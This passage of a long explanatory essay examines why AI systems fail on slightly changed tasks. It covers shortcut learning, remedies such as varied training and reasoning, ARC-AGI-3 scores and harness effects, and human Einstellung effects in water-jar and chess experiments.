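The first factor on the right is how likely the answer is as text, and the second is how well it fits the question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's rough attempt at decoding favours the right answer by 10 to 1, but the wrong answer is 50 times likelier as a piece of text. The wrong answer then wins by 5 to 1. If more careful work raised the evidence for the right answer to 1,000 to 1, the right answer would win by 20 to 1. A network doesn't have to calculate anything in this form, but a good predictor of text will behave roughly as if it did. This would explain why models answer an altered riddle as if it were the famous one, and why they do so less when they have worked examples or time to reason.

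Word counts alone are a poor guide to which answer a model will give. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models in 96 categories. In only 14 categories, the models' favourite answer was also the most common word among all the answers they gave. For example, potato is a more common word than carrot, but it made up only 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables. These questions had no right answer, so the results don't conflict with those of McCoy and colleagues.

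In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for the source of such errors inside three small models with seven or eight billion weights. They changed either the names or the format of the numbers in 677 grade-school mathematics problems, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". In 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs, the model solved the original but not the variant. These rates overstate the net loss, because the researchers did not count pairs in which the model solved only the variant. In every model, reformatting the numbers hurt performance more than changing the names.

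A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state of each layer into a provisional guess at the next word. Han and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the top guess differed between the original and the variant:

| Model | Layers | First difference, answer went wrong | First difference, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
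| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17.2 | 19.5 |

The guesses diverged about two layers earlier, on average, when the answer later went wrong. In those cases the difference also tended to grow in later layers, while in the others it stayed small. But the layer where the guesses first differ is a weak predictor of failure. Given one pair that led to a wrong answer and one that didn't, picking the one that diverged earlier would identify the failure only 54 to 61% of the time.

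The researchers then tried to repair the errors by copying a layer's internal values from the model's run on the original problem into the same layer during its run on the variant. This corrected 43 of 60 errors in Llama-3-8B, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Models of similar size can therefore fail on the same small changes for different internal reasons, so a repair that works for one model may not work for another.

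### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest puzzles

Researchers can know exactly what a much smaller model was trained on. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training text contained a random starting board and the moves another program had used to solve it. After a million such texts, the model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

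Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few unnecessary moves and lost by trying to move a tile that was stuck. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It had assigned its first mistakes a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none. Every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had seen a million examples of how to finish such a board. But these boards came after a long series of moves, and almost certainly never at the start of a text. What the model learned from them did not carry over to texts that began one move from the solution.

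People usually learn to solve easy puzzles before hard ones, so it would be strange for someone who could solve the hard ones to fail on this easy board. But the easy board was unfamiliar to the model. The experiment shows that a network can succeed on thousands of new cases with a method that doesn't work on the simplest one. It used a small model trained only on this task, so we can't infer from it how often large models fail in this way.

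### Same or different?

The best-known dispute about whether varied training could ever cure such failures concerns a vision task, judging whether two shapes are the same. The answer depends on the relation between the shapes, not on what either one looks like. Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* described the debate in 2021, when most of the evidence came from convolutional networks, which detect simple features of a picture, such as lines, and combine them into more complex ones.

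In 2018, Matthew Ricci, Junkyung Kim and Thomas Serre trained deep networks on pairs of outlined shapes. The networks reached up to 75% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, but did much worse when the shapes were larger or further apart. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski later raised accuracy above 90% by using 50 layers instead of six, but they did not test pictures of a different kind. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers did test such pictures, and found that drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one often cut a network's accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance.

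Puebla concluded that convolutional networks are very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. He and the psychologist Chaz Firestone thought that the networks lacked a basic reasoning ability that more data or cleverer training could not supply. Firestone pointed out that ducklings and bees can tell same from different. Funke accepted that the networks had not learned the general concept, but warned against concluding that they could not learn it. Adam Santoro of DeepMind cited a mathematical proof that neural networks can in principle approximate any function.

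The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, so it doesn't settle the question. The right weights also existed in the example with two inputs. But a failure on thicker lines doesn't establish a permanent limit either, since a rule that works only for thin lines may have fitted the training pictures perfectly. A better test would vary thickness, size and distance during training, and then change some feature that had always stayed the same. If the network still succeeded, it would have learned something close to the relation itself. The evidence in the article supports Puebla's view of the networks he tested and Funke's caution about deep networks in general.

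### More varied training

If shortcuts cause brittleness, training on more varied cases should help, because a cue that varies independently of the right answer stops being useful. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) using CoinRun, a video game whose levels a program can generate as needed. The player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, then tested them on levels the agents had not seen.

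Agents that trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that trained on a new level every time, about two million in all, did best on new levels. Training on more levels therefore helps, but it is very inefficient compared with how people learn, since a person who had mastered a few dozen levels would hardly need thousands more.

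Other changes helped when the number of training levels was fixed at 500. Covering random parts of the picture with coloured rectangles and penalising large weights each improved the agents' scores on new levels, and making the agents' actions more random helped more than either. But combining the rectangles and the weight penalty with a further standard technique was only slightly better than using one of them alone, which suggests that these three techniques address much the same weakness.

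The same group then built Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, much as they do in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that generalized. This casts doubt on whether the Atari agents in earlier studies had mastered their games in the sense the argument from brittleness requires.

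The new levels in these experiments came from the same generator as the old ones, so they tested agents on new cases from the training distribution. CoinRun levels varied in thousands of ways, but the coin was always at the end. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere. Agents trained on the ordinary game often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as the shortcut explanation predicts. Training on varied levels had taught them to handle new obstacles, but it could not teach them that the coin mattered more than the end of the level, because the two were always in the same place.

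Designers can also remove a misleading cue from the input, which is why a shifted picture barely affected the Atari agents that received positions relative to the player. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from sorting stars from moons by location. This remedy takes little effort and can be almost completely effective, but only against changes the designer has foreseen.

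A more ambitious approach is to vary the task itself. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small artificial languages in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so the network had to work them out from a few examples each time instead of memorising them. It then interpreted new combinations of words about as accurately as people did. This is evidence that ordinary neural networks can learn to combine familiar parts in new ways. But the network still failed on instructions longer than any it had practised, so here too the gain was largest for the kind of novelty that training had included.

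### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Another remedy is to change what training rewards. Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning has the model make its own attempts and strengthens those that end in a right answer. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, compared the two on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. They trained a language model with seven billion weights on stories and dialogues, then made small edits that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike".

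| Training | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, altered | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 46.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| Imitation | 83.1% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 85.3% |

After training by imitation, the edits lowered the model's score by 17.1 points on OpenToM, a set of stories, and 14.1 on ToMATO, a set of conversations. After reinforcement learning, the drops were 7.9 and 4.7 points, roughly half and one third as large. Some of the remaining drop doesn't reflect a weakness in the model, because many of its errors were on stories whose right answer the edits had made unclear. The untrained model's scores dropped by almost nothing, but its OpenToM score was already low before the edits.

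The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was responsible for the gain, because the model wrote out its reasoning after reinforcement learning but gave only an answer after imitation. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the model scored 78.7% on the original OpenToM questions, which is worse than imitation. They report no results for this model on the altered questions, and they didn't train a model to imitate written reasoning. The gain therefore comes from combining reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and the written reasoning was essential.

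The study also includes a direct test of the shortcut explanation. Of eight popular theory-of-mind datasets, four contained shortcuts. On one, Hi-ToM, a model could answer 95% of the questions by naming the place where an object was when a particular character left the scene. The researchers trained models on ExploreToM, another of the four, and then tested them on Hi-ToM:

| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
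|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Imitation | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every method brought scores close to perfect on the first dataset and made the model worse on the second. Hi-ToM contains a shortcut that makes it a flawed measure of understanding. When the researchers trained on OpenToM, which is cleaner, reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the score on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 71.0%. The same method improved or damaged transfer depending on whether the training data contained a shortcut, because rewarding right answers can't correct a model that reaches them for the wrong reason.

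### Reasoning before answering

Longer reasoning should reduce a model's bias toward likely answers, because it gives the model stronger evidence about the question. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. On ciphers, o1's accuracy was 47% for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. o1 was much more accurate on both, but the gap between them did not shrink. Its error rate was about five sixths lower than GPT-4's on likely answers and only two fifths lower on unlikely ones.

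The gap between common and rare versions of a task shrank with o1, which at first scored about the same on both. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did substantially better with alphabetical order than with the less common reverse order. Even where its scores were about equal, it sometimes reasoned for much longer on the rare version, as it did when forming acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9% accuracy) rather than the first (100%).

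More recent models gain even more from reasoning on some simple tasks. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a high level of reasoning, and no model did worse on any question. GPT-5.4 got one of the questions wrong all 100 times without reasoning and right all 100 times with it, so reasoning corrected a consistent error rather than random slips.

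Reasoning helps much less when the wording is damaged. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step about questions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Reasoning reduced its errors overall, but the damage still lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without reasoning. The damage also lowered the quality of the reasoning. This fits Humanity's First Exam, where extra reasoning did little to reduce errors in reading pictures. A model that misreads the question may get the wrong answer even if it reasons correctly from there.

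### Larger models

Larger models are usually less brittle, but comparisons seldom vary size alone. The Procgen experiments did, and larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. The smallest network, which had the same design as the one in DQN, almost completely failed to learn. In the image tests by D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost 74% of its accuracy on pixelated images, while BiT lost 36%. BiT was larger, but it had also learned from far more pictures, so either difference could explain the result.

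Among language models, the benefit of size depends on the model family and the kind of change. On the altered multiple-choice questions that Romanou and colleagues used, the average loss for Llama 3.1 fell from 11.45% with 8 billion weights to 5.72% with 70 billion. For Qwen 3, it rose from 4.60% with 4 billion weights to 6.63% with 8 billion, then fell to 3.57% with 32 billion.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found a much clearer effect with a different kind of disturbance. The researchers gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, with an error planted in it, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The five models with roughly eight billion weights or fewer lost between 25 and 58 points of accuracy. The others lost at most eight, and two lost nothing. Larger models often recalculated the step, while small ones carried the error forward. Size helped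 less when the researchers changed the units partway through, for instance from minutes to seconds, and GPT-5.2 still lost eight points. Some answers may have been marked wrong unfairly in that test, because many of the questions did not specify which units the answer should use. The study tested recovery from faulty work, which is a different skill from solving an altered problem, but one a model needs to catch its own mistakes.

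Making a model larger can't make up for a shortcut in its training data. When Zhong and colleagues used clean data, a model with seven billion weights scored about six points higher on OpenToM than one with three billion, both after imitation and after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. When they trained the same two models on ExploreToM, both scored between 93 and 97% on that dataset but at most 36% on Hi-ToM. The larger model had more capacity to learn a better rule, but the shortcut was enough to do well on ExploreToM.

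## Can AI systems now learn an unfamiliar task as efficiently as people?

In games designed to test this, the best AI systems of late 2026 need fewer moves than a typical person to learn an unfamiliar task, if they can remember their own reasoning. But they cost much more than a person, and outsiders can't tell how much they practised on similar games beforehand. Learning efficiently matters for brittleness because varied training mainly prepares a system for the kinds of change it included, while a system that can work out a new task as it goes could also cope with changes nobody foresaw.

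### Intelligence as efficient learning

In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much it practised, and how much the tasks differ from what it practised. On this view, skill alone is no evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests.

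Suppose two people play a card game equally well, one after five practice games and the other after 500. Chollet's definition counts the faster learner as more intelligent, unless that person had already spent years on similar games. To compare them fairly, we would teach both a game unlike any they know and see how quickly they learn it. Chollet's tests do the same with AI systems, using tasks that neither the systems nor their developers are supposed to have prepared for.

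### Grid puzzles

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle described by the programmer Willison (2024), the grid contains rectangles and single blue squares. In the solution, a line joins the blue squares and every rectangle it crosses turns blue. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising this rule would help little with the next puzzle.

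Making language models larger barely raised scores on the test. Chollet wrote, in a comment that Willison reproduced, that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. It had trained on the test's public puzzles, but Chollet still thought it adapted to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

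The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several steps or rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on its latest test. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Results*).

The foundation also holds a yearly competition in which entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use companies' largest models. The best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.20 each (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Three other teams also passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

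### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

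Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers relied only on knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested whether any two games were too similar, which was probably the case if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

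The score depends on how many actions a system takes on its first encounter with a game. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the system's number of actions, and h is the number taken by the middle-ranked person among those who finished the level. If h is 10, a system that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than h.

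A score of 100% is considerably better than an average person's. Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation says humans can solve all the games, meaning that some people solved each one. The human figure h also leaves out everyone who failed the level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

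### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. The table shows how scores on the hidden games rose during the rest of 2026. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, whereas the Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
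|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

OpenAI investigated the July score because GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten much longer video games, such as Pokémon FireRed. It found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so about forty would fill that space.

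OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise a long history instead of losing the start of it (compaction). With these changes, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the same games, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The 38.3% isn't comparable with the 7.8% in the table because the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

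GPT-6 Astra did much better, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had also reached 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

Many other models still fail at the ARC-AGI-3 games. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, scored 61.3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.82% on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The list doesn't identify the harness behind each score, and poor memory may explain some of the gap. Still, a model can do well on the puzzles and very badly on the games, so success on one test of adaptation doesn't reliably predict success on another.

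### Written hypotheses and small programs

Early game-playing entries mostly searched for a sequence of moves that happened to work. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture, and used those predictions to explore as many possibilities as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

The best systems now write down how a game works. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the position. In one game, its notes recorded the current level, the direction a hub was pointing, the length of each mechanism and what each control did. With such notes, it could work out the result of a move before making it.

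Some harnesses have a model write the rules as a computer program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action will change them, and checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far. If they match, it uses the program to plan its next moves. If a later prediction is wrong, it revises the program and the plan.

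*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that used a similar method and ran offline. Its agents tested guesses about the rules with short series of actions. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remained available when the conversation became too long for the model to see at once. The entry scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Alexis Fox and her co-authors, whose paper won first place, kept a record of everything the model saw and did, and let the model search it with code.

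These systems learn a game without changing their weights, and everything they learn is kept in their notes, files and conversation history. The Atari agents with frozen weights had no comparable record to draw on. The new methods are closer to the Schema Network, which also learned rules and planned with them in Breakout. But its designers supplied the form of the rules and the list of objects, whereas GPT-6 Astra found its own way to describe each game.

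In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, who has long argued that deep learning needs explicit symbols, welcomed this as a vindication and wrote that the key question is how robust the ability is. The results partly support him, since the models improved while using the kind of explicit rules he recommended. But a trained network wrote those rules itself, which is evidence against a strict version of his view.

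### How much of the ability comes from the harness?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that the harness deserves most of the credit. With reasoning set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the benefit may have come from a better record of the game.

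But the title of Constantin's article goes too far, because a similar memory did much less for the model that OpenAI had released two months earlier:

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The newer model did far better in both columns, even though it played harder games. OpenAI's harness in July may have differed slightly from the Provider Adapter in September, but this is unlikely to explain a 60-point difference. The highest scores required both the model and its memory.

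The Provider Adapter harness contains no information about the games. It lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as human players do. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products, so it is reasonable to count them as part of the system.

Other harnesses contain strategies that people developed while studying particular games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes one from Duke University, which researchers built using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the score was 0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that scores from such harnesses partly reflect their designers' intelligence, and in April it planned to use no harness for official scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts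 both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. This changes the policy but is compatible with the original objection, which was to preparation for these particular games.

For the same reason, high scores on the public games are weak evidence. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 100% was on the public games, and the 30% matches the model's score on the hidden ones. Zeng and colleagues reran any game on which their system scored below 80 and kept the better result, so their 99% doesn't measure only first attempts.

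The standard harness still reveals a weakness in the models. They can choose what to note for later, and perfect notes would make up for most of what they forget, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 30 points lower with this harness than with the Provider Adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 scores only about 17 points lower, so it may be better at deciding what it will need to know.

### Does training on similar games count?

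Chollet's definition accounts for earlier practice, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions a system takes in the game. The designers tried to make earlier practice useless by making each game new. If they succeeded, the score is a fair measure of learning, but it overstates the learning efficiency of any system that had practised on many similar games.

This kind of protection has failed before. A developer can have a model invent thousands or millions of puzzles in the style of a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The test's hidden puzzles then differ from the training puzzles only in their details. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not companies intended it. It cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers. The prompt did not name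 the test or mention colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

The foundation therefore published only 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less. But the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% within six months of the public games' release. A company could have generated many practice games in that time, and outsiders can't check whether any did. Some preparation for the competition is publicly known. Frieder used reinforcement learning to train the model behind one entry in each track, although not on the test games.

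As with Frostbite, people bring years of experience to a new game. A fair comparison under Chollet's definition would have to weigh that experience against a model's training, and nobody has a common unit for the two. A model that practiced on thousands of puzzle games made to resemble the test would have much more specific preparation than the human testers had. It would be like the card player who learns a new game quickly after years of playing similar ones.

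Even in that case, the models would have learned something more general than the Atari agents did, because they could work out the rules and goal of a new game of a broad type in a few minutes' worth of moves. It would still be unclear how broad that type is. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card-based video game released after the model's training data ended. This is some evidence of wider ability, but the game is a sequel, and the model had probably read a great deal about the original.

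### Fewer moves, more money

The test measures efficiency only by the number of actions taken. A system can reason for any length of time before a move, or try hundreds of moves in a program that imitates the game, without lowering its score. The foundation chose this measure because it penalises blind trial and error and allows direct comparison with people.

The choice probably favours machines. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. This gave them much more reason to save time than to save moves, and people can often press a key to see what happens more quickly than they can think it through. The testers might have used fewer actions if they had earned a bonus for doing so.

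People are still far more cost-efficient. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 a game. Human testers tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost at most $16, plus $5 if it succeeded. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Even if only one attempt in three had succeeded, each finished game would have cost about $52. These payments exclude the cost of running the testing centre but include whatever it took to persuade people to come.

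Better play can reduce the cost. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 and scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it used more reasoning per move but needed fewer moves. Constantin reports that on games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter cut the text Astra processed by 49%.

The competition entries are evidence that good results don't require spending so much. The winning ARC-AGI-3 entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% offline, and Frieder's system played on a single graphics processor with a nine-hour limit. However, these systems are more specialised than GPT-6 Astra, so some of their savings during the test come from preparation beforehand.

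### What ARC Prize expects next

The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it has not said that GPT-6 Astra meets this definition. It designs its tests to find whatever gap remains between AI and people, so it expects to replace each test once systems master it.

In April, Chollet and his colleagues argued that reasoning models do well only where they know enough about the field and their answers can be checked exactly, while people can reason without that much knowledge. The ARC-AGI-3 scores since then are evidence against the strongest reading of this claim about models, because the hidden games draw on very little specialised knowledge. But the games do provide a form of checking, since the player finds out when a level is complete. Marcus also expects GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can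 be checked, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

The foundation now says the remaining gap is in invention. According to Faisal, it accepts that AI can work through open problems that someone has stated formally, and it cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, will require new ideas rather than the use of known ones.

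The meaning of a failure on ARC-AGI-4 would depend on how well people do on it. The foundation included a game in ARC-AGI-3 only if members of the public had solved it on their first encounter, so a system that failed lacked an ability that some ordinary people have. If ARC-AGI-4 meets the same condition, low scores will again point to a difference between AI systems and people in general. If its tasks require originality that is rare even among scientists, a system could fail and still learn unfamiliar tasks as well as most people do.

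## How robust are people when a task is slightly changed?

People also fail on slightly changed tasks, including some they would have solved easily if they had never practised the original. But they often notice when a familiar method stops working, and can change it after a single failure. The argument from brittleness depends on the assumption that a person who had mastered the original task would not fail the variant, and researchers often take this for granted. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), for example, describes current AI models as "affected by minor perturbations to which humans are robust". Psychologists have been testing how robust people are since about 1940, and have found that it depends heavily on the kind of change.

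### Water jars

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to work out how to measure an amount of water using three jars. Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, list the problems. In one, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100

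The same method, B − A − 2C, solves all five practice problems. The five test problems that follow look just like them:

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | works | A − C |
| Test 2 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | works | A + C |
| Test 3 | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | fails | A − C |
| Test 4 | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | works | A + C |
| Test 5 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | works | A − C |

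Luchins and Luchins give the 1942 results for 79 students who had used the long method on the last two practice problems. The students had two and a half minutes per problem. On tests 1 and 2, 82% of their answers used the long method again. On test 3, where that method gives 42 instead of 25, 56% of the students failed, although they only had to fill jar A and pour off 3 units. On tests 4 and 5, 64% of answers went back to the long method. Psychologists call this sticking with a familiar method the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

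The practice seems to have caused most of the failures. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that only 5% of a comparison group that skipped the practice problems failed test 3.

Test 3 is the only one of the five tests on which the long method fails. On the others it gives the right amount, and Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that someone used to it needs only a few seconds. Looking for a shorter method would probably take longer. But the failures on test 3 are a fairly clear case of brittleness. The students had learned a method from problems that it always fitted, much as a network learns a shortcut, and when it stopped working, many of them could not solve a problem that needed only a simple subtraction.

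The effect is stronger in some people than in others. When Luchins and Luchins repeated the experiment half a century later with students at a technical university and a military academy, the share who failed test 3 ranged from 6% to 22% across groups. The failure rate was lowest among students who worked on paper with the full time and highest among those who had only 100 seconds per problem. Luchins and Luchins suggested that the later students knew more mathematics, had been drilled less at school, or had heard of the famous problems. In *Einstellung defused*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn weakened the effect by having people work with real jars of water, although Shulman reports that the Luchinses had little success with the same idea in 1950.

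### Chess players who miss the shorter win

Five practice problems don't make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They showed the players a position with two ways to win. One took five moves and ended in a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a player sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win.

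All of the players saw the smothered mate first, and then said they were looking for a shorter win. The researchers gave those who didn't find one a second position, in which moving one piece had made the smothered mate impossible but left the three-move win. They also gave this second position to weaker players who had not seen the first position.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win, smothered mate possible | Found the short win, smothered mate impossible |
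|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

A familiar solution reduced the strong players' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, whom they would almost never lose to. Only the grandmasters were unaffected, and all of them found the short win. Twelve other experts who were shown both solutions greatly underestimated the effect, guessing that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

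*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet) uses eye movements to help explain these failures. Candidate Masters kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives. The idea they already had directed their attention to whatever supported it. When one player learned that the short win had been there all along, they insisted that it must have been a different problem (Bilalic and McLeod, 2014).

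These players still found a win in five moves, which would have been enough in a real game. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is a mistake. In one position, a familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and 8 of 17 experts chose it. In three others, a similar move was a blunder, and none of the experts chose it. They looked at it early on, then gradually shifted their attention elsewhere.

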